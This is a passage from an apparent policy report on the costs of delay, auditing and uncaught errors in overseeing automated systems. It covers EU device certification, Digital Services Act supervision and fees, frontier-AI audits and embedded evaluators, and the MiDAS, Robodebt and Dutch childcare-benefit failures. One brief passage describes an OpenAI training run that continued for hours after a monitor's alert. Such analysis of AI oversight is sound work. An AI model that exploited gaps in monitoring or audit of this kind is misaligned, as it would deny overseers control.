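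| Time from contract to system and product certificates | Notified bodies (36) | Manufacturers (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0% | 6% |
| 6–12 months | 11% | 18% |
| 13–18 months | 53% | 21% |
| 19–24 months | 28% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 8% | 33% |

Neither column shows what share of certificates took a given time. Each notified body counts once, however many certificates it issues, and the bodies differ widely in size. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association, counts two members with more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 with fewer than 300. If the largest bodies are slow, most manufacturers will deal with a slow body even if most bodies are quick. The manufacturers chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance were probably more willing to do so. The true times are likely somewhere between the two columns, and it is safe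 to say that certification typically takes more than a year.

The work starts before the contract. Preparing the application alone took 44% of the manufacturers six to twelve months. The wait between application and contract is usually shorter. In the bodies' records for February 2026, it was under two months in 65% of cases, although 42% of the manufacturers reported more than three months in the earlier survey.

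In June 2025 the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked the notified bodies to estimate how this time was split between them and the manufacturers. On average they attributed 44% of it to their own checking of documents and 56% to manufacturers revising them. Estimates of the bodies' own share ranged from 20% to 90%, and the bodies have an obvious interest in blaming the manufacturers.

Not all of the 56% is time lost to faults. A manufacturer that has to rewrite a clinical report may have a safe device but poor paperwork. Poor paperwork seems common, since only 14 of the 52 bodies reported in February 2026 that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. But the rules require manufacturers to prove safety on paper, so the audit itself causes some of the revising.

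A shortage of certifiers doesn't currently seem to be the main cause of the delay. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 certifiers were taking on new clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. The same number said that manufacturers asked to postpone submitting their technical documents, and nearly all of those certifiers said the postponements disrupted their schedules. Here too the parties disagree, because 80% of the manufacturers said they generally met agreed deadlines. A certifier that reserves an expert for March and receives the file in May can't recover the lost working time.

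*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets common procedures and time limits for the EU's notified bodies. The consultancy I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists the maximum times as 30 days to review the application and sign the contract, 120 to audit the quality system, 90 to assess the technical documents and 20 to make the final decision. The limits appear to apply from 25 February 2027, according to QbD Group, another consultancy.

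These limits count checking time but leave out much of the repair time. Casus Consulting explains that the clock can stop while a manufacturer fixes failures to meet the requirements or answers justified questions. A body also can't refuse a certificate merely because the time has run out. The effect may therefore be modest. If the stages run one after another, a body has up to 230 days after the contract. The bodies' present share, 44% of 13 to 18 months, is roughly 175 to 240 days. The slowest bodies would have to speed up, but a typical manufacturer might notice little difference unless its own revisions became quicker.

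Developers of AI products may care more about the time limits for approving changes. According to NSF, a testing and certification organisation, these are 30 days to review a planned change to an approved device, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to issue the amended certificate. A developer that retrains a model every week could not send each version through a procedure that may last 140 days. It would have to make fewer changes, bundle them, or agree in advance with the notified body which changes need no new approval. Some AI products will also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, although lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

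### Appeals against platforms' decisions

Online platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts, normally with immediate effect. A user in the EU who objects can complain to the platform. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the user can also go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified.

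The body has 90 calendar days from receiving the complaint to decide, and up to another 90 in highly complex disputes. If the user complained to the platform first, that adds to the wait. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement, so a user may win after three months and still not get the post back.

The law requires each body to report every year how many disputes it received, how they ended and how long they took on average. A body can fall behind and still report a low average if it closes easy disputes within a week and leaves difficult ones open, because the average covers only closed disputes. The number of open disputes and the age of the oldest are better signs of a backlog.

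Overturn rates, the share of disputes in which the reviewing body decides against the platform, are also easy to misread. Users dispute the decisions they find most unreasonable, so a body could overturn half of the cases it sees even if the platform gets 99% of all its decisions right. And if the body decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed content, a high overturn rate may partly measure the platform's lack of cooperation.

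The deadline matters more for some disputes than for others. A shopkeeper wrongly suspended from a platform loses sales every day until the account is restored. A post about an election loses nearly all its value once people have voted, so restoring it on day 90 is hardly better than restoring it on day 180.

### What a day of delay is worth

The simplest way to value a delay is to multiply the number of people waiting by the days they wait and the loss per day. The difficult part is the loss per day, which is the benefit people go without, minus whatever they later recover. A claimant who eventually receives all the arrears loses only what it cost to manage without the money, such as interest on a loan or a fee for late rent.

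Suppose each working day of delay costs a new claimant $5 in the invented agency. When 40 cases arrive a day and each is delayed by a quarter of a day, the delay costs claimants $12,500 a year, far less than the $300,000 the agency spends on reviews. At 43.9 cases a day and a ten-day wait, the delay costs about $549,000, more than the $329,000 spent on reviews. The agency could raise its capacity to 48 cases a day by adding a third of a post, for about $30,000 a year. Its own accounts would show this only as a loss, because claimants bear the cost of waiting.

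Delay can help the person waiting. If the AI system proposes to stop a benefit and the agency keeps paying until a reviewer has looked at the case, a wrongly flagged claimant gains from every day of delay. If 20 of 100 such proposals are wrong and the benefit is $20 a day, a ten-day wait lets those 20 people keep a total of $4,000 that the agency owes them. The agency also pays $16,000 to the other 80, who are no longer entitled to the benefit.

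In dollars, the delay does four times as much harm as good, but that ratio is too simple a measure of its effects. The $16,000 passes from taxpayers to claimants, and the agency may recover some of it, whereas a family that wrongly loses its income may also lose its home. How much weight to give each side is partly a moral judgement. The example still shows why an agency can't use one figure for the cost of a day's delay in all its decisions.

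The same reversal occurs with whole systems. Suppose the agency's developers have a new version ready that would cut the error rate from 5% to 4%. With 100,000 unreviewed decisions a year and $400 per error, each month of waiting for approval costs about $33,000. If the new version would instead raise the error rate to 6%, each month of waiting saves the same amount. The agency needs the audit because nobody knows beforehand whether the new version is better or worse.

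How much people lose from a delay also depends on what they can use in the meantime. A patient who has no alternative to a delayed device may lose a great deal. OpenAI's customers still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI's claim that Sol is nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price is roughly right, most customers lost little by waiting until November.

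Measuring delay in days leaves out products that never arrive. Of the 152 medical-device manufacturers in the Austrian survey, 73 had stopped supplying some devices to the EU market since 2021, and 46 of these said one reason was that revenue did not justify the cost of getting the device approved again. They cited the cost rather than the wait, and many also mentioned low sales or products at the end of their life. Still, anyone who relied on one of those devices faces an indefinite delay.

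### Checking before or after a decision takes effect

An agency that reviews a decision before it takes effect delays the correct decisions along with the wrong ones. If it reviews afterwards, the correct decisions go ahead on time, but the wrong ones do harm until somebody reverses them.

Whether to review decisions before or after they take effect depends mostly on how common errors are and how much harm they do per day. Suppose reviews take equally long either way. In the riskiest tenth of the agency's cases, one decision in five is wrong, so reviewing first makes five people wait to spare one person from an error. That is worthwhile if a day under a wrong decision does more than five times as much harm as a day of waiting. In the remaining 90,000 cases, one decision in 30 is wrong, so a day under a wrong decision would have to do more than 30 times as much harm. Reviewing the risky cases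 before decisions take effect and the rest afterwards is therefore a reasonable starting point, even before counting the cost of reviewers.

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect is worth a long wait when the harm from an error is hard to undo, even if errors are rare. Nothing makes up for unnecessary surgery, whereas arrears can largely make up for a late payment. Claimants would also always prefer the review to come first when they lose nothing by waiting, as when an existing benefit continues during the review. The objection then is the money that the agency pays out in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing.

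If the agency reviews decisions after they take effect, it also needs a way to select cases for review. Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal would miss many errors. The agency can instead send reviewers the same risky cases they would have checked beforehand, but this saves no work.

Even a quick alarm doesn't stop harm by itself. In the September incident at OpenAI, according to Mint, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. At a benefits agency, reviewers may take weeks to reach a flagged case.

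Sometimes an agency can pay a claimant provisionally and review the claim later. This spares honest claimants the wait, but if the reviewer finds that the system wrongly approved the claim, the agency has to ask for the money back from someone who may already have spent it on rent.

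## How oversight institutions grow and who pays for them

An agency can shorten its backlog by hiring reviewers, but the reviewers need managers, software and a budget, and eventually someone will want to check their work. Public bodies that oversee AI systems grow in much the same way. They can add staff, spending, legal tasks or layers of checking.

These measures don't always move together. Staff numbers, for example, depend on how people are counted. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) grew from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 in December. The Commission counted only about 36 full-time posts for the period, because many people joined late and staff spent some of their time on other tasks.

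Spending can rise without any extra work getting done. The average cost to the European Commission of one official rose 9%, from €217,516 in 2024 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2025) to €237,657 in 2025 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

A government can add legal oversight tasks without creating a new institution, as New York City did when it gave enforcement of its hiring-audit law to an existing city agency. Growth in the layers of checking is the hardest to see, because each layer usually belongs to a different organisation with its own accounts.

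### Power's argument about auditing

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made the best-known criticism of this growth in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos. He described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. He developed the argument in a book, *The Audit Society* (1997).

Michael Power starts from the distance between those responsible for a service and those who provide it. A government that leaves work to hospitals, contractors or semi-independent agencies still has to answer for the results. It can't watch all these providers, so it demands audits.

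A hospital treats too many patients for an outside auditor to judge each treatment, so the auditor examines how the hospital checks its own quality, such as whether it has a procedure and whether the right person signed the form. Power calls this "the control of control". It makes audits affordable, but it means auditors don't assess patients' care directly.

To pass an audit, a hospital has to write down its aims, choose measurable indicators, and keep records that an outsider can follow. Some of these records help doctors, but it keeps others only because an auditor will ask for them.

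Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In what he calls decoupling, a separate office produces the paperwork and everyone else works as before, so the audit has little effect on the service. In colonisation, the audit changes the work too much, and staff pursue whatever the indicators measure at the expense of things that are harder to count.

Failures tend to produce more auditing. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people blame the auditor or the existing standards and call for stricter ones. They less often ask whether any audit could have found the problem. And since the public now relies on auditors instead of trusting doctors or managers directly, somebody has to vouch for the auditors, who therefore acquire standards, inspectors and auditors of their own.

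The same could easily happen at the invented benefits agency. Suppose an outside auditor wants proof that the agency's reviewers really consider each case, so the agency has them fill in a six-minute form. For the riskiest 10,000 cases, the forms take 1,000 hours a year, or two-thirds of a full-time reviewer's time. At the agency's rates, this adds $60,000 to the $300,000 it already spends on reviews. The auditor can now confirm that reviewers gave a reason in every case, but a reviewer who simply agreed with the AI system can also write a plausible reason.

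Power's account is persuasive about how audits change organisations, but it is weaker evidence on whether there are too many audits. He drew mostly on institutional history and examples, and did not compare otherwise similar organisations that had different amounts of auditing. Much of the paperwork he criticises also has legitimate uses. For example, a written reason for a decision helps a claimant who appeals, even if the agency started recording reasons for its auditor. Power wanted to reform auditing rather than abolish it, with checks closer to the work, more discussion and less reliance on a few numbers.

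### When growth is needed capacity

The obvious reply to Power is that an institution with no staff has to grow before it can do anything. If lawmakers give a regulator five employees to supervise twenty companies, the companies may reasonably expect nobody to read their reports. Hiring is part of the cost of having the law, and the early growth rate means little because the regulator starts with almost no staff.

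Auditing the auditors can also be cheaper than it sounds, provided that each layer checks only a sample of the work below it. Suppose a second team rechecks a tenth of the agency's 10,000 reviews, a third team rechecks a tenth of those, and so on without end. The total cost is:

total = cost of the first layer ÷ (1 − share rechecked)

If each layer rechecks a tenth of the work below it, the total cost is about $333,000, only 11% more than the $300,000 for the first layer. If each layer rechecked half, the total would be $600,000, double the cost of the first layer.

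The formula works less well when each layer is a separate institution. The second team's 1,000 cases take 500 hours, or a third of a reviewer's year, and cost $30,000. A new public body can't run on a third of one employee's time. Even two employees at the agency's rates would cost $180,000, six times the cost of the rechecking, and that excludes the cost of annual reports and legal defense. This is a reason to give the work to an existing institution, although one that belongs to the agency would be less independent of it.

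Whether growing an oversight institution is worthwhile depends on what the new staff do and whether the organisations they supervise fix the faults they find. Hiring people to investigate cases adds capacity, but hiring them to document compliance for another layer of oversight may not. The EU's Digital Services Act is a good place to look for evidence, because the European Commission has to publish what its supervision under the Act costs.

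### Supervising the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the software that platforms use to remove posts and recommend content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These services must assess and reduce the risks that their algorithms create, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, explain their algorithms to regulators, undergo independent audits and pay a yearly fee to the European Commission (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

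The table shows how the European Commission's supervision has grown. The figures for 2026 come from the Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2025), and those for 2027 come from the 2026 document of the same title. Amounts are in millions of euros and cover only the tasks that the fee pays for. The fee charged in one year pays for the next year's work.

| Year | Full-time posts | Staff costs | Other costs | Total costs | Fees charged that year |
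|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from 16 November 2022) | 36 | 7.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 45.2 |
| 2024 | 81 | 12.6 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| 2025 | 138 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 270 | 34.8 | 19.5 | 54.3 | 42.9 (planned) |
| 2027 (estimate) | 270 | 40.4 | 18.2 | 58.5 | – |

From the first period to 2025, the number of posts nearly quadrupled, but spending rose by only 63%. One reason is that the Commission initially bought much of its expertise from elsewhere. In the first period, €15 million went to agreements with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service. By 2025, the centre's algorithm specialists received €1 million from the supervision budget. Some of the new posts may therefore replace expertise previously bought through these agreements, although the Commission doesn't give this as a reason for hiring.

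The Commission also relied more on contract agents, who cost it little more than half as much as officials. Contract agents filled 92 posts in 2025, up from 8 in the first period, while officials and temporary agents went from 25 posts to 34.

Hiring took longer than planned in both 2024 and 2025. The Commission recruited 51 people in 2024 and 80 in 2025, but many arrived late in the year, and spending on staff was 35% below the forecast in the first year and 28% below in the second. The 270 posts in the estimate for 2026 are therefore better read as a target. Even if all 270 were contract agents, the cheapest kind of staff, employing them for a full year would cost €35.6 million, more than the Commission budgeted. According to a footnote, the estimate allows for people who work only part of the year.

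The 138 posts in 2025 amount to about six for each of the 24 services under supervision at the end of the year, which is not obviously excessive for investigating companies such as Google and Meta. The Commission has since added WhatsApp, in January 2026, and, according to Peers, ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August. It made its estimate of 270 posts for 2027 in June, so those posts may have to cover more work than it expected.

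The larger staff has also taken cases further. The Commission had opened 10 formal proceedings by the end of 2024 and 19 by the end of 2025. In 2025 it sent companies seven preliminary findings and issued its first decision that a platform had broken the law, fining X €120 million. It sent just over 80 requests for information, down from about 100 in 2024, but a request takes far less work than a decision that has to withstand a court challenge.

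This looks more like useful capacity than ritual, but it is weak evidence about whether users are better off. The fine was nearly three times the year's supervision costs, but a fine moves money from X to public funds, so the difference is not a profit. The benefit of supervision is the harm it prevents, which the Commission's accounts don't measure.

Some of the new work fits Power's description well. The posts planned for 2026 cover investigating platforms, but also running databases, supporting a board of national regulators, handling recruitment and administering the fee that pays for this work. In 2024 the Commission paid for an accounting system to monitor how it spends the fee. The Commission doesn't publish the number of posts for each task, so outsiders can't work out how much of the growth goes into investigations.

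The accounts also leave out much of the DSA's oversight. Each member state has a regulator for smaller platforms, and these regulators sit on the board that the Commission supports. In 2025 the board met nine times and its working groups met sixteen times. The Commission's figures include the cost of organising the meetings but not the salaries of the national officials who attended.

### How the platforms' fee works

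Taxpayers paid for the first period of supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Since 2024 the largest platforms have paid for most of it, although the EU budget still covers tasks such as monitoring national laws and issuing general guidance. These tasks cost €3.6 million in 2025, about 8% of what the European Commission spent on the DSA.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how platforms share the bill. In simplified form, each service starts with this amount:

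basic amount = total cost × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

U rises with the service's average monthly users in the EU, and T depends on how many days of the year the service was on the Commission's list. A company with several listed services adds up the amounts and compares the sum with a cap of 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the sum exceeds the cap, the company pays only the cap, and the companies still below theirs share the rest. The Commission repeats this step until it has distributed the whole cost.

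An invented example with three companies, a total cost of €50 million and a full year on the list shows the effect.

| Company | Monthly users | Group profit | Basic amount | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €40 billion | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| B | 200 million | €80 billion | €20 million | €40 million | €30 million |
| C | 100 million | none | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

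Company C pays nothing, although it has 100 million users whom the Commission has to protect. Company A has already reached its cap, so B pays C's €10 million, and its total bill is 50% higher than A's for the same number of users. The cap protects companies that can't afford supervision, but the most profitable ones subsidise the rest. It also makes the Commission's fee income depend on the industry's profits. To raise €54.8 million, the Commission needs companies whose combined profits are at least €110 billion.

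The amounts are small for the companies and for the public. A company pays at most 0.05% of its profit. If the platforms passed on the entire €54.8 million by raising advertising or subscription prices, that would be about 12 cents a year per EU resident.

A regulator funded by fees from the companies it supervises doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. That makes its budget more secure but removes one of the usual restraints on growth. The EU rules impose others. The Commission has to publish its cost estimate in advance and report its actual costs to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It also can't keep a surplus. It spent €15.7 million less than forecast in 2025, so it plans to deduct that sum from the fees it charges in 2026. The planned fees therefore fall to €42.9 million, although the estimated costs of supervision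 rise.

### The dispute over the fee

TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Commission over their first bills, arguing that its method was flawed and led to disproportionate fees (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for all three platforms, but on fairly narrow grounds.

To divide the bill, the Commission needed to know how many users each service had. The companies counted users in different ways and some wanted their figures kept confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates with data from the market-research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It explained the method in an annex to each company's fee decision.

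The General Court held in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the Commission could use one method for all services, because the fee depends on their relative size and consistent figures therefore matter more than exact ones. But the court found that the Commission was wrong to set out the method in annexes to its fee decisions. The DSA requires a delegated act, a kind of supplementary law that the Commission adopts after consulting national experts and that the Parliament or the Council can block. The annexes had not gone through that process.

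The judges did not question the duty to pay. They temporarily kept the annulled decisions in force because an immediate refund could have left the Commission without money to supervise the platforms. The Commission has to correct the fault within a reasonable time, at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

That period has not started because an appeal is pending. The Commission appealed on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. It was already planning to change the fee rules before the judgment. *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025) reported in May that the Commission intended to propose an amendment by the end of June.

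The Commission listed two pending lawsuits about the fee in its first cost report, five in its second and eleven in its third, six of which concern the fees for 2025. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat object to, among other things, the way the Commission counts users and its use of the whole group's profit to calculate the cap. Changing the legal form of the method would not resolve these objections.

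All the companies still paid their 2025 fees on time, so the lawsuits haven't stopped the supervision. But the cases take up lawyers' time on both sides, and the Commission has to pay TikTok's legal costs for the first one unless it wins its appeal. Other companies have gone to court over whether they belong on the list. Zalando and Amazon both lost, according to Peers, and have appealed.

### The platforms' own auditors

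Article 37 of the DSA also requires each listed platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, in addition to the fee. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify why it won't.

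The first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions as well as positive ones, so the auditors did not approve everything their clients had done. But some of the duties are vague. Platforms must "diligently" identify and assess the risks that their services pose to, for example, elections and mental health. An auditor can establish that a platform wrote a risk assessment, consulted experts and followed its own procedure, but whether the platform was diligent enough is a matter of opinion, and the platform knows far more about its algorithms than the auditor does. An audit that checks only the procedure is what Power meant by the control of control.

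Other questions have clearer answers. For example, an auditor could check a random sample of posts removed by moderation software to estimate what share were removed wrongly. The reviewers would still have to agree on which removals were wrong and be able to read many languages.

The platform also chooses the auditor. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't let the same firm audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. But a platform that dislikes a report can hire a different firm the following year. X replaced an auditor that had criticized it, and any audit firm that hopes to keep a large client will notice. The change alone does not prove that X wanted a milder verdict, because companies change auditors for many reasons and the new firm may be just as strict.

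The Commission does not have to accept an auditor's conclusions and can investigate for itself. This limits both the damage a lenient audit can do and the savings from auditing. The Commission can concentrate its staff on the faults that audits report only if it trusts the audits. Otherwise, the platforms pay for an annual audit and also, through the fee, for officials to repeat the auditor's checks.

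### New checks on frontier AI developers

Lawmakers and companies have proposed similar arrangements for frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits of these developers from 2028. Two California bills deal with the auditors, and some developers have volunteered to let outsiders work on their premises.

The Illinois approach resembles Article 37 and raises the same question of who chooses the auditor. It may also face a shortage of suitable auditors. The small number of frontier developers means that not many auditors are needed, but they must understand systems that few people outside these companies have worked on. If supervising a frontier developer took as much work as supervising a large platform, five developers would occupy about 30 people. That comparison is very rough, because platforms and AI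 models pose different risks. The Commission's late hiring suggests that even a team of that size could take longer to assemble than planned.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol in a public register and provides a way for people to report misconduct by them. A register costs little to run if officials only record names, but customers then can't use it to judge which auditors are competent. Checking competence and investigating complaints would require specialist staff, so the register's usefulness depends largely on how much the state spends on it.

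SB 813, also from California, would hand more oversight to private bodies. A 2025 version of the bill would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

This would keep much of the cost off the state budget and give developers a reason to seek certification. But because certification brings legal protection, even a certificate from a lenient certifier would be valuable. Private certifiers competing for customers might therefore lower their standards, and the attorney general would need enough technical staff to notice. If a bad certificate prevented an injured person from winning compensation, that person would also bear part of the cost.

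*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside an AI developer for long periods instead of visiting once a year. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

Evaluators who are present while a company trains and tests a model could raise problems before it sets a release date, when repairs are cheaper. They could also follow frequent changes that would make a yearly audit out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers. Evaluators admitted under a voluntary pledge depend on the company for access, which it could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

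Working alongside the same people every day can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. For this reason, the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. Developers could adopt the same rule, but each replacement would need time to learn how the company works, and more qualified evaluators would be needed.

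## What uncaught errors cost

*Error cost* is the loss that a wrong decision causes, whoever bears it. The invented benefits agency uses a single figure of $400 per uncorrected error, but this cost has several parts. The person affected may lose income or pay a debt they don't owe, and may then fall behind on rent or become ill. The agency has to find the file, work out the right answer and refund the money. Some errors also lead to compensation, lawsuits and public inquiries. People who hear about the errors may stop trusting the agency and not claim benefits they are entitled to.

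The losses to society from uncaught errors are the harm that money can't repair and the hours that caseworkers, lawyers and judges spend putting things right. Refunds and compensation, like a regulator's fees, only transfer money, but official figures often cover only these transfers.

When an agency wrongly approves a claim, taxpayers bear the loss. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a study of fraud-detection software in welfare, cites a US government estimate that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim or accuses a claimant of fraud, the claimant bears the loss, and taxpayers share it only if somebody later discovers the mistake.

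A wrongful accusation can cost a claimant far more than the disputed sum, because the agency may add penalties and the claimant may lose a home or a job. A wrongful approval rarely costs much more than the money paid out, but that loss appears in the agency's budget and the claimant's losses do not. This gives managers a reason to buy software that looks for overpayments.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

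According to Gilman, MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who had honestly reported a week without work seemed to have hidden income. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave them ten days to reply. Because MiDAS searched the previous six years, many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. If they didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded fraud. The agency stopped their benefits and demanded repayment with penalties of up to 400%. Until August 2015, no human took part in these decisions.

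The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud-penalty cases from the period. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

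The computer alone decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). This implies that the agency also reversed about 44% of the remaining cases, in which staff presumably played some part. Human involvement may have helped, but many false accusations remained. A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing, since some may have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

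The state refunded $20.8 million. The agency settled a class action for $20 million in 2024, and two contractors settled another case for $180,000. The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, so the 44,000 reversed cases probably involved about 35,000. Refunds and settlements come to roughly $1,200 per wrongly accused person. That figure excludes another settlement of $55 million, which was still awaiting final approval in April 2025 and seems to cover a wider group of claimants.

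The harm to claimants may have been much larger. Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at more than 1,000 in one passage and more than 11,000 in another. If each bankruptcy cost a family $10,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $10 million on the lower count and $110 million on the higher. The higher total is nearly three times what the state and its contractors paid. Some of these people had lost their jobs and might have gone bankrupt anyway.

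### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used a fixed rule, not machine learning. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits office.

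In an invented example of the flaw, a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless she sends in evidence to the contrary, the average becomes the basis of her debt. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$3,250 that she doesn't owe.

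The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, but some people did owe something once officials had recalculated their debts from better evidence.

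The government promised to refund the money and in 2021 also settled a class action for A$112 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), A$8.4 million of this went to legal costs and about 394,000 people were to share the rest. That is an average of about A$260 each, before distribution costs.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. These documents led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

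About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, about A$3,500 remains per person. Many will receive less, because those who don't want their losses assessed individually can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000. These fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court expects the last individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

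Correcting errors this late is expensive. The administration budget alone is A$480 per registered claimant, whereas a case review in the invented agency costs $30. Assessing a psychiatric injury takes far longer than checking a payslip, but the late claims are difficult partly because the original errors had been causing harm for years.

The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to be the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts. The government had no right to those debts, so giving them up isn't a real loss.

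The Royal Commission estimated that the Australian government spent A$971.4 million on running the Robodebt scheme and winding it up, and saved A$406.2 million, for a net loss of A$565.2 million. The estimate is quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The second settlement could raise the net loss to about A$1.1 billion. The government had expected to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

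The Commission did not try to quantify the wider harm to society. Several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. The second settlement allows claims from people who became mentally ill after such a death, but it caps compensation for a personal injury at A$50,000, so the amount paid is a poor measure of the harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm rated how suspicious a parent was, whereas the Australian rule calculated a debt. According to Gilman, it associated low incomes and ethnic minorities with a higher risk of fraud, and used dual nationality as one of its data points. She cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to be singled out.

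The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents and made them repay benefits and fines, often thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence, but couldn't find out what evidence was missing from their applications. Over 1,600 children went into foster care. Gilman attributes the vast majority of the accusations to administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting, but gives no error rate. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than seven years after the algorithm's introduction.

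The state has promised victims up to €30,000 each. If 30,000 parents received the full amount, the payments would total €900 million. This figure is unofficial, and the final bill is likely to be higher because the state also has to pay claims assessors and compensate families with larger losses.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Inferred income and recorded fraud | Calculated debts from average income | Rated parents' risk of fraud |
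| Time until the practice stopped or the government fell | 1 year 10 months | 4 years 4 months | Over 7 years |
| People affected | About 35,000 wrongly accused (estimate) | About 433,000 | Up to 30,000 |
| Known error rate | 85% of fraud findings made by computer alone | All debts based only on averaging unlawful | None |
| Refunds and settlements per person | About $1,200 | About A$3,300 | Up to €30,000 promised |

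The last row shows what governments and contractors have paid or agreed to pay. These amounts depend as much on politics and lawyers as on the harm done, so Michigan's claimants did not necessarily suffer less than Dutch parents. Still, all three amounts are well above the $400 assumed for the invented agency. That figure may be reasonable for a late payment, but it is far too low for a false accusation of fraud.

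### When one fault causes thousands of errors

A caseworker who misreads a payslip makes a *scattered error*, which has no effect on the next file. Averaging produces *systematic errors*, because the same rule makes the same mistake in every similar case until somebody changes it. The damage from a systematic fault therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts:

wrong decisions = wrong decisions per month × months until somebody fixes the fault

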